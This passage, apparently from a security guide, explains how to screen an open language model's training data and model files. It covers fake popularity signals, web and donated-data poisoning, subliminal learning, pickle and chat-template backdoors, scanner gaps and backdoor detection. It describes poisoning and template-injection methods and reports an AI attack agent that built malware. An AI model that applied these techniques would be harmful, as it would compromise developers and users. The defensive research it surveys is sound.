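### Fake stars, likes and downloads

Users often treat popularity as a sign that a project is trustworthy. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched public activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for fake stars (a star is GitHub's equivalent of a like). They looked for accounts that starred one repository and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within 30 days of each other.

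Researchers found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on GitHub and 18,617 repositories that had probably run campaigns to get them. In July 2024, the peak month, such campaigns involved 16.66% of all repositories that received at least 50 stars. Their detection program can't prove that anyone bought a particular star, but 90% of the suspected repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. The program also detected 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign.

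Most of the deleted repositories seem to have been malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. He and colleagues sorted a selection of the surviving repositories by hand and found that 16.6% were AI and language-model projects, the largest group after spam and phishing.

GitHub's ranking seems to have resisted most of the fake stars. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared in an archive of its Trending page, though the archive covered just five programming languages. Fake stars attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability. That may still be long enough for someone spreading malware, who needs victims for only a few days.

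Hugging Face's ranking failed in at least one case. In May 2026 the malicious copy of an OpenAI release reached first place on the hub's trending list, with 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 657 of those likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. A few hundred accounts were apparently enough to reach the top, although *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics* (2025) rates measures based on user accounts as the hardest to fake of those it examined, because an attacker has to automate account creation.

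Account age may not help much in deciding who can contribute. Research by He and colleagues found that accounts in coordinated star campaigns stayed active about as long as ordinary ones. GitHub nevertheless plans to let projects use account age as one way to exempt contributors from the limit on open pull requests.

Bots and automated software tests inflate download counts without any intent to deceive. *The ATOM Report* (2026) says this particularly affects small models, but finds that Hugging Face's counts still correlate strongly with other usage data. The counts are therefore useful for comparing established model families, but a sudden surge is weak evidence of whether a new repository is safe.

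### The case for and against identity checks

Identity checks would make contributors more accountable. A banned contributor could not easily return under another name, and maintainers who found one poisoned dataset could check everything else the same person had contributed. The prospect of legal action might deter some attackers. These benefits depend on someone discovering the poisoning, and a backdoor may go unnoticed for years. Checks also don't reveal intentions, and attackers can use stolen identities or recruit people with genuine documents.

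Identity checks would mostly burden honest contributors. Some need anonymity because an employer or government might punish them for their work, and others have no accepted documents. Requiring deposits instead would exclude people who can't afford them. Wren could lose the data it needs most, which comes from speakers of languages that the web barely covers. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* warns that the easiest short-term protections will narrow routes into open-source work that took decades to build. It suggests asking newcomers for small signs of engagement, such as explaining their changes and responding to reviewers. This would take some of their time without requiring money or loss of privacy, but it would stop careless contributors more often than patient attackers.

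The case for checking identity is stronger for people who can approve changes or publish releases, since there are few of them and each can do a lot of damage. Requiring identity documents from everyone who offers data would exclude many more people, and maintainers would still have to inspect the same datasets. Wren could accept the Breton questions from an anonymous donor, provided it decided whether to train on them based on the dataset's contents.

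## Screening contributed datasets

Wren's maintainers can screen the Breton questions in seven steps. They pin the dataset to an exact version, record its source, remove duplicates, run automatic filters, have people read a random sample, train a small test model on the data, and then decide whether to admit the dataset. The same steps apply to web text, although there is far more of it and usually nobody to ask about it.

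### Fixing the version and recording the source

A dataset can change after someone has reviewed it, so the maintainers compute a cryptographic hash of the reviewed copy. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that would be different if anyone altered a single character. Anyone who later trains on the data computes the hash again and rejects the file if the two don't match. This takes seconds for a donated file, but it doesn't show whether the reviewed copy was safe.

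Many large web datasets have no fixed contents to compare. For storage, privacy and copyright reasons, their makers publish only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could replace some of those contents by buying expired domain names. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. Another list, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day it came out because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the domains had expired by then.

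Even smaller shares can do damage. The team replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the altered copy. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the visitors, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

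Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a hash for every image, and the makers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, did so. The team also added an optional hash check to the download tool that accounted for about three quarters of the traffic to the team's own domains. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Publishing hashes also does little if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

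Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because many websites had resized or re-encoded their pictures. A strict check would discard over 60% of the images still available, while a looser check that tolerates resizing would be easier to fool.

Wikipedia has a different weakness, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then keeps the vandalized version permanently. At the time of the research, snapshots covered the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that well-timed changes could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in the English snapshot. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison,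 and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Rate limits and bans would keep the real numbers lower, but a project like Wren depends heavily on small editions with few moderators.

The team suggested taking the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying the moderators' corrections before release. They estimated that a day's wait would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch in time from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. Wren's maintainers could get much of the benefit by waiting a few days themselves and leaving out any edits that volunteers revert in that time.

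Along with the hash, the maintainers record who sent the data, where the text came from and, if a model wrote it, which model. If one dataset turns out to be bad, they can then find everything else from the same source. However, a contributor can lie about the source, and proving which data went into a model is a separate problem.

### What web filters let through

Removing duplicates stops an attacker from gaining much by posting one document thousands of times, but it misses documents that make the same point in different words. Standard web filters then remove pages that are too short, repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. Developers built these filters to improve model quality, with no attacker in mind.

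Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how often poisoned reader comments would get past the filters behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most of the text in such datasets. They replaced genuine comments with poisoned ones, averaging 37.5 words, only in their own copies of the pages to avoid harming real websites. Each percentage in the table is a share of what reached that stage.

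| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents, enough for the gibberish backdoor. This is feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would fail only because the page has no comment section. On pages that have one, about 4% of comments would get through.

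The three filters removed most of the pages but did not single out the poisoned ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with poisoned comments passed 5.5% of the time, a difference Graf and colleagues found was not significant. The filters score whole pages, so one short comment hardly changes the result. Removing duplicates made no difference either. Attackers could not use advertisements to insert poison, because Common Crawl saves each page before the ads load.

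The 0.13% is an estimate for one set of filters, and it may be too high, because many websites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show. Poison that gets into the data doesn't necessarily change the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over its rival, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. After pretraining, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The harmful command that Hu and colleagues planted survived the same kind of training, so whether the effect fades may depend on the behaviour or on how the attacker writes the text.

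Propagandists already seem to be trying this. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of articles, almost certainly to influence language models. Its audit found the network's content in Common Crawl. The text would still have to pass each developer's filters, and even then it might not affect a model's answers.

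Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before filtering, treating pages with open comment forms as riskier, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find recent additions. These measures would suit English, which has enough text that losing some matters little, but comments and forum posts may be a good part of the text available in Breton. The English-language filter in the table would discard Breton pages altogether, so Wren needs filters of its own. An attacker would also need fewer pages to make up a large share of the text in a small language.

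### How well filters work on donated data

Filters can work very well against crude poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of filter on fine-tuning datasets from earlier research. One flags examples containing words that appear far more often than in an ordinary dataset. The other is a language model that judges which examples look suspicious. For two of the datasets, the researchers tuned the word filter to the attack and gave the judge a full description of it, which a real project would rarely have.

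| Dataset | Word filter: recall | Word filter: false-positive rate | Model judge: recall | Model judge: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a conspicuous trigger | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Biographical details that produce the Hitler persona | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Harmless-looking answers about Israeli dishes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

False alarms do much less harm here than in a scan of finished models, because the project can leave out a flagged example without investigating it. If 100 of the 40,000 Breton questions carried a conspicuous trigger, a judge with the rates in the first row would remove all 100 along with about 2,400 good ones. Wren could easily accept that loss, as long as the discarded questions didn't come mostly from one dialect or subject.

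An attacker who can practise against a filter is much harder to stop. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic asked Claude, the company's own model, for fine-tuning examples that would make a small experimental model misaligned without being flagged by a screen much like those Anthropic applies to its real training data. Claude could test its data against the screen repeatedly, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately designed the test to favour the attacker, and Anthropic also relies on other defences.

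When an open project publishes its filters, any attacker can run a copy and submit only the datasets that pass. Limiting how many datasets each person may submit therefore doesn't help. Wren could keep part of its screening private, but then outsiders couldn't check how it chose its data.

### Reading a random sample

One advantage of having people read a random sample of documents is that attackers can't practise against the selection. The chance that the sample contains poison depends on the number of bad documents and the fraction read, not on the size of the corpus. If a corpus contains 250 bad documents and a project picks each document with probability s, the sample misses all of the bad ones with probability (1 − s)²⁵⁰. A 0.1% sample therefore contains at least one bad document 22% of the time, and a 1% sample 92% of the time.

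The amount of reading depends on the size of the corpus. The table assumes 100 million documents that take five minutes each to read. Its last column also assumes that a reader recognises only one bad document in ten.

| Sample | Full-time work for one reader | Contains a bad document | Reader recognises one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 years | 22% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 40 years | 92% | 22% |
| 10% | 400 years | nearly 100% | 92% |

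Recognising a bad document matters as much as how many documents are read. Reading 1% of a dataset with a one-in-ten chance of recognising a bad document gives the same result as reading 0.1% with perfect judgement. The documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues looked like ordinary technical prose, and a tired reader could easily miss one.

Sampling works much better on a donated dataset than on a web corpus. If 100 of the 40,000 Breton questions were bad, a random sample of 1,200 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Reading 1,200 short questions and answers takes a day or two, though Wren would need a Breton reader who has no connection to the donor. One clearly malicious example is also reason enough to reject the whole donation. In a web corpus, finding one of 250 bad documents leaves the other 249 in place unless reviewers can trace them through the record of sources.

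### Poison that nobody can recognise

Some harmful data contains nothing that a reader or filter could find. In the owl experiment, one model's preference passed to another through lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Other researchers have since reproduced it and tried to establish when it happens.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reported subliminal learning in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, but not in Llama 3.1. The effect disappeared when all the weights were trained instead of using LoRA, the usual method of fine-tuning through an adapter. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before it was trained on numbers generated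 by a model with a preference for wolves. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, and in 12.9% when it had none.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, which makes it less likely to spread by accident. An attacker may find it more dependable, because open projects publish their training settings and Wren's donor could test the attack with the same ones beforehand. Subliminal learning also doesn't always need an adapter. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, observed it while training all the weights of a Gemma model, although in most runs it disappeared as training continued.

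The effect also occurs in ordinary language. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a model that had a favourite animal to paraphrase sentences on other subjects, and kept only the faithful paraphrases. Training another model on them raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and by 18.1 points even when the sentences contradicted that preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding from preferences to learned skills and backdoors.

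Most of these experiments need the two models to share a base model, but Draganov and colleagues found a variant that works across model families. They had a model with a hidden preference for a person, country or religion write short answers to everyday questions, then removed every answer that hinted at it. The two filters that had caught crude backdoors flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told the judge exactly what to look for. They flag clean data about as often, so they did no better than chance. After the informed judge had filtered the pro-British data, a GPT-4.1 model trained on it still named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of 50 test questions. When another model had reworded every answer, the figure was 44%.

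Every training example in the main experiments was poisoned. The strength of the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, unlike the backdoors that needed only a fixed number of examples, so a donor who supplies one dataset among many would have less influence. The poisoned examples looked harmless to the team, but it did not formally test whether other human readers would notice anything wrong.

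Researchers are working on ways to find such data from its effects. Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given behaviour, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it can't do this reliably. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reviews several newer methods, including one that can identify the affected part of an otherwise harmless dataset. For now, a dataset's record of sources may be more useful than its text. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the model that wrote the data for unwanted traits. Wren can do this only if the donor names that model truthfully.

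### Training a test model

Before admitting a dataset, maintainers can train a small model on it and test the model's behavior. This test may reveal effects that are invisible in the text, such as a strong preference or a general decline in honesty. It will miss a backdoor if the testers never use the trigger. A small model can also give false reassurance, since Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor worked far more often in larger models.

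Questioning the test model can also miss problems developing inside it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments in which models were trained on 6,000 examples, some of them deliberately wrong. The models began to misbehave broadly only when between 25% and 75% of the data was bad. An internal signal linked to the misbehaviour was already active at 5%, when the models still scored 0% on tests of misaligned behaviour. A project that can measure such signals gets an earlier warning, but it has to know which signal to look for.

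Clarke and colleagues showed that a dataset that has no effect alone can become harmful once a project adds clean data. They told a Qwen3-8B model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a particular first name. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists, never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A model trained on the combined lists answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't.

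A model trained for equally long on only the 5,000 poisoned lists still answered in English, so extra training time doesn't explain the result. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all or none were.

The likely explanation is that when the model is trained only on the poisoned data, where the name and the number task always occur together, it links the German to the task, which is more prominent. Ordinary conversations contain no lists of numbers, so the German never appears in them. The clean lists include the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the cause, and the name then works as a trigger in any conversation.

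Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

Here P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constant a is the model's resistance to linking the trait to the task, and c is its resistance to linking the trait to the trigger. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

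Mixing clean data with poisoned examples sometimes made the poisoning more effective. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks under a system prompt that asked it to cheat. Training on these examples alone produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the model without this training. The rate rose to 15.7% when honest answers to similar tasks made up four fifths of the examples, and to 9.7% when general instructions replaced those answers. In an image classifier, clean pictures also raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

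This undermines testing each contribution separately. Wren's maintainers could train a test model on the Breton questions, find nothing wrong, and then combine them with similar questions from honest donors. The honest questions would supply the contrast that the backdoor needs. The donated file would not have changed since the test, so its hash would still match.

A better test is to train on Wren's whole fine-tuning mixture twice, with and without the new dataset, and compare the two models. This takes more computation, and the maintainers would have to repeat it whenever they added similar data, because a dataset's approval holds only for the mixture they tested it in. Even then, they would see a difference only if their questions included the trigger. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only small models, almost always with adapters, and did not test pretraining. About 500 poisoned examples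 were necessary even with 100,000 clean ones, so the effect doesn't make every stray bad example dangerous.

### Ratings and user feedback

Many projects also collect preference data. People choose the better of two answers from the model, or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, these ratings train a separate model that scores answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. An attacker can poison this process without writing any text, by consistently favoring bad answers.

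An attacker seems to need a fairly large number of ratings. In a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr, which Clarke and colleagues summarise, poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data did not produce a universal backdoor, one that works on any request. If Wren collected 20,000 comparisons, 5% would be 1,000 ratings, ten times the 100 poisoned examples that were enough in one fine-tuning experiment. But each rating takes only a click, so if anyone can submit ratings without registering, one person could supply 1,000 in a few days.

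Text filters help little here because both answers may be ordinary output from Wren. The maintainers can limit each account's influence and ask people they trust to repeat a random sample of the comparisons. If 5% of the ratings were malicious, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include some. But honest people often disagree about which answer is better, so a few odd choices would stand out only if they came from the same accounts or favoured the same thing.

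## Checking a model file before opening it

Most people never see Wren's training data. They download the finished weights and have to open the file before they can test what the model has learned. Opening some files can let an attacker take over the computer.

### Where a model keeps its programs

Pickle files can run code because they store a model as instructions for rebuilding it, which Python carries out when someone loads the file. Most of the instructions assemble numbers into tables. But some can import any function installed on the computer, and others can call it, because complicated models need functions to rebuild their parts. An attacker can use these instructions to import and call a function that runs system commands. Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June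 2026. The publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

A repository can also include custom loading code. Libraries such as Hugging Face's Transformers can run common model designs, but developers of a new design have to supply the code for it as Python files. The library runs these files only if the user allows it through the trust_remote_code setting. It can then run them before it reads any weights, so a safe weight format gives no protection against malicious code in them. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, describe the same risk on two other hubs, ModelScope and OpenCSG.

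Chat models come with a chat template, a small script that turns each conversation into a single text for the model to process. It marks which parts come from the user, the model and the developer. Templates can test conditions and insert text, so a malicious one can add a hidden instruction whenever the user mentions a certain subject. The software that runs the template normally isolates it from the rest of the machine, but the model still treats the added text as an instruction from the developer.

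SafeTensors and GGUF, the usual format for compressed models on personal computers, both store weights as data.

| | Pickle | SafeTensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contents | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Weights and a list of their names, shapes and positions | Weights, settings and usually a chat template |
| Can loading run code from the file? | Yes, unless the loader restricts it | No | No, but the template runs before every reply |
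| Can the file hold bytes that the loader never reads? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where is the chat template? | In a separate file | In a separate file | Inside the model file |

The SafeTensors format prevents code from running when a file is loaded. It also rules out a program appended after the weights because, as Düzgün explains, the loader rejects any file that the declared weights don't fill exactly. A repository can still contain malicious templates and custom code alongside a SafeTensors file.

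### Fake models and an agent that robbed itself

In September and October 2026, an attacker used seven accounts to publish 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face, passing them off as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (2026) reports that Pluto Security, which found the repositories, thinks the targets were people who run models on servers with graphics processors. The most popular repository contained no model, and its script installed a cryptocurrency miner as soon as a user allowed custom code. It had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, though Pluto warns that this is not the number of infected servers. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. Hugging Face's scanners found nothing because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the script was new Python code in an ordinary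 file. Hugging Face removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

On 24 November an AI agent published a fake Llama model, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The security company JFrog traced the model to ARTEX, an agent built for attacking computer systems. The model's files were meant to steal keys and passwords from servers and post them to Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the files on its own machine and published its own keys.

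The agent had put the malicious code in both custom Python files and pickle files, and had written a chat template meant to break out of the template software. By default, current versions of PyTorch, the library that loads most pickle models, block these pickle files, and Transformers blocks the template attack. Someone with up-to-date software was therefore at risk only if they allowed custom code. Five hours later the same account published a second model that had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

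### Poisoned chat templates

A chat template can be poisoned without pickle or custom code. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the templates of 18 models from seven families without changing the weights. Each altered template inserted a hidden instruction to give subtly wrong answers, but only when the user's message contained a particular trigger phrase. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each condition. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and 15% with the altered template and the trigger. Without the trigger, accuracy with the altered template stayed within about two percentage points of normal on average, so an ordinary benchmark would not have detected the change.

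Agents were vulnerable too. In 567 triggered trials across three models, the agent carried out the attacker's instruction 69% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen's lower rate to its often concentrating on the user's task or running out of space while reasoning, not to better safety. When the attack worked, Qwen explicitly prioritised the hidden instruction in its reasoning. Defences against malicious web pages and emails mostly failed, because the template adds its instruction before the agent starts work. One cut the attack's success rate against Mistral on a second benchmark from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

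Attackers have now used poisoned templates on Hugging Face. On 26 November 2026, a scan that Düzgün ran for the security site Malspark found five malicious GGUF models, from two accounts, among the hub's 3,273,389 public repositories. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The hub counts downloads, not people, so fewer users may have been affected.

One account had appended a Windows remote-control program to two of the models, after the weights. It later changed their templates so that the models began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program. The other account's three models told coding agents to download and run a script. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), loading any of the five models did nothing by itself. The user had to run the command or give an agent permission to run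 commands. Anyone who downloaded the first account's models before 26 November got the hidden program but not the template that used it.

Düzgün's count of five does not include every poisoned model on Hugging Face. The scan read 572,184 templates without running them and looked for data hidden in GGUF files. It did not search for malicious Python code and could not detect a backdoor in the weights. It also covered only what was online that day, two days after Hugging Face disabled the 13 repositories that JFrog had reported.

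That is about one malicious repository in 650,000, compared with one in 2,500 among the recent uploads that Ali and Case scanned. Much of the gap is probably because the scans looked for different things and the hub removed some malicious repositories. Ali and Case also identify only two of their 41 malicious models as real-world malware, so serious attacks may be closer to one in 50,000 of those uploads.

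### What the hub's scanners miss

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploads and displays the most severe verdict, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). One scanner can therefore catch an attack that another misses. The paper's tests included one attack that only Protect AI's scanner detected, and the hub marked the model as unsafe. But a false alarm from any one scanner is also enough to get a harmless model marked as unsafe.

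PickleScan, one of the hub's scanners, checks the functions a pickle file imports against lists of dangerous and safe ones. ModelScan also uses a list of dangerous functions. The tool described in *PickleBall* (2025) instead allows only the functions that a given type of model needs to load. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, runs the model and records the operating system calls it makes. They compared all four on 84 files labelled malicious and 252 benign ones.

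| Tool | Malicious files missed | Recall | Benign files flagged or blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 5 | 94% | 16 | 6% |
| ModelScan | 9 | 89% | 16 | 6% |
| PickleBall | 0 | 100% | 51 | 20% |
| ModelShield | 37 | 56% | 0 | 0% |

Only nine of ModelShield's 37 misses show a real weakness. Those files required Windows or software missing from the test machine, and a hub can't reproduce every user's computer. Of the other 28, 23 did nothing harmful when they ran (most only printed a message), four contained errors or lacked a file they needed, and one had no malicious code.

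The scanners that rely on lists did much worse on new uploads. PickleScan caught 56% of the 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's large scan, and ModelScan caught 29%. As with published data filters, an attacker can test files against either program before uploading them. The comparison favours ModelShield, however, because it includes only models that ModelShield detected, and nobody knows how many it missed.

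One of the 41 was the remote-control model that stayed online for three days. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, a March 2026 report on it, says that every scanner on the hub had either returned "No issue" or not finished. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, far too small for any version of Qwen2, so a size check would have exposed it.

False alarms are also a problem. Among the popular pickle files that Qin and colleagues examined, 8,859 had a valid result from the hub and another 685 did not. The hub labelled 2,998 files "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, an image-recognition model that has a legitimate use for a function attackers also favour. Users have little reason to take the labels seriously when a third of the files with valid results carry a caution and every "unsafe"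 label turns out to be wrong.

Qin and colleagues also ran PickleScan on the 21 "unsafe" files and the 685 without a result, and it wrongly flagged 25%. That rate was four times as high as in Ali and Case's test, perhaps because the selection favored awkward files. Their own scanner, DITTO, traces how a file would use each suspicious function, without running the file, and uses a language model to assess whether that use is normal. On their own benchmark, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 benign ones. At that rate, it would still raise 7,000 false alarms per million benign files.

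The hub's scans seem to miss poisoned templates. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned GGUF models, which they later removed, and the completed scan of one showed no warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

Reading all the templates would be manageable, because in April 2026 the hub's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct ones. At ten minutes each, one person could read them in about three months of full-time work, and would then only have to read new ones.

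### Seven checks before the first run

Someone who wants a compressed copy of Wren for a laptop can start by checking which account published it, not just the model's title. Anyone can name a repository Qwen2, but publishing from Alibaba's account requires access to it. This check takes seconds and would have exposed the fake Qwen2 models. It is little help in judging the many honest volunteers who compress other people's models, a job developers often leave to them. Wren's maintainers could help by publishing compressed copies themselves.

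Next, the user pins the version, which means requesting the same version of the repository every time by the identifier Hugging Face gives it. In Düzgün's main case, the templates were clean when the models were uploaded, and whoever ran the account changed them days later. A user who had pinned the earlier version would not have received the malicious template, but the file would still have contained the hidden program.

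For the weights, SafeTensors is the safest choice, and GGUF at least contains no code that runs on loading. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the user can load it with PyTorch's restricted mode, which has been the default since version 2.6. PickleBall's tool, which also restricts loading, blocked every malicious file in its test but refused to load 36 of 51 YOLO models. A project can spare its users this problem by converting its models to SafeTensors before release.

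Custom code should stay switched off unless someone has read the Python files in the pinned version, but switching it off doesn't always work. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a model's configuration file run code even with the setting off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x (Tarre, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, 2026). A month later, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three similar flaws in the hub's library for image generators. This check therefore includes keeping the library up to date.

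The user then compares the chat template with the one that Wren's maintainers published. Fogel and colleagues released a program that does this line by line. Their own backdoor added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long, which is easy to miss when reading but obvious in a comparison. However, many organisations change templates for good reasons, such as adding safety rules, and the program flags those changes too. Fogel and colleagues consider the false alarms too numerous for this to work at scale. They suggest that hubs search for the combination of features typical of a backdoor, but admit that a careful attacker could disguise it. It is easier for a laptop user to ignore the template in the file and load the original one, which avoids having to judge whether a change is malicious.

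Rebuilding the file is a similar approach. A GGUF file specifies where each table of weights begins and ends, so a program can copy only the specified contents into a new file. Düzgün's free tool does this without changing the weights. It would have removed the remote-control program even if nobody had recognised it. Antivirus software raised no alert on the live files. The rebuilt file may have a different hash from the download, so the user has to record a new one.

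The last step is to run the model for the first time in isolation, on a machine or in a sandbox with no passwords, private files or open internet connection. ModelShield automates the monitoring of such runs. Half of its scans finished within 12.3 seconds and 90% within 35.5 seconds. If every scan took 35.5 seconds, one machine could scan 2,200 repositories, roughly the hub's net daily growth, in about 22 hours. Very large models and updates to old repositories would add to that time, but a few more machines could probably handle the extra work. A short test run can still miss code that activates only on a particular input. It would probably also have missed Düzgün's hidden program, which did nothing until a person ran the command.

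These seven checks take little effort, and a hub could run most of them on every upload. A safe format, a rebuilt file and the original template each block a whole class of attack, even if nobody recognises the attack. But none of the checks tests what the weights have learned.

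## Testing weights for hidden behaviour

Suppose a stranger offers Wren's maintainers a fine-tuned version of the model that answers Breton questions better than their own. The weights come as SafeTensors, the chat template matches the original, and the model does well on a benchmark of several thousand questions. The benchmark score is almost no help in detecting a backdoor, because the questions don't include the trigger.

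Random guessing won't find the trigger either. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which gives about 33 trillion possible three-token sequences. A tester who tried a million a second would need just over a year to try them all, and five-token sequences would take about a billion years. The trigger may not even be a fixed string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers that depend on a combination of subjects, on the tools an agent can use, or on events over several turns of a conversation. A model that passes every test in a chat window may therefore still misbehave once someone connects it to email and a command line.

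Wren's maintainers have the weights, though, so they can do more than ask questions.

### What TrojAI learned

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began its TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out whether anyone could detect a backdoor in a finished model. In 2022 it extended the programme to cover more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors. Teams from universities and companies built detectors for models that classify images, process text or learn by trial and error, and eventually for large language models. The organisers ran the detectors on models the teams never saw, and the US standards agency NIST hosted a public leaderboard. Keeping the test models hidden stops teams from tuning a detector to them, but it doesn't show how the detector would do against an attacker who has a copy of it.

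Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe two main approaches.

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of tampering. Researchers typically collect clean and deliberately backdoored models of the same design. They compute summary statistics for each model, such as the size and spread of the weights in every layer, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then apply the classifier to the suspect model. This is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model.

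The method worked best on small models for which a reference collection existed. It did much worse on large models, where the traces became statistically insignificant. A backdoor that altered a million weights would change one in ten in a model with ten million weights, but only one in 7,000 in Wren, which has about seven billion. A hub would also need a new reference collection for each new model design.

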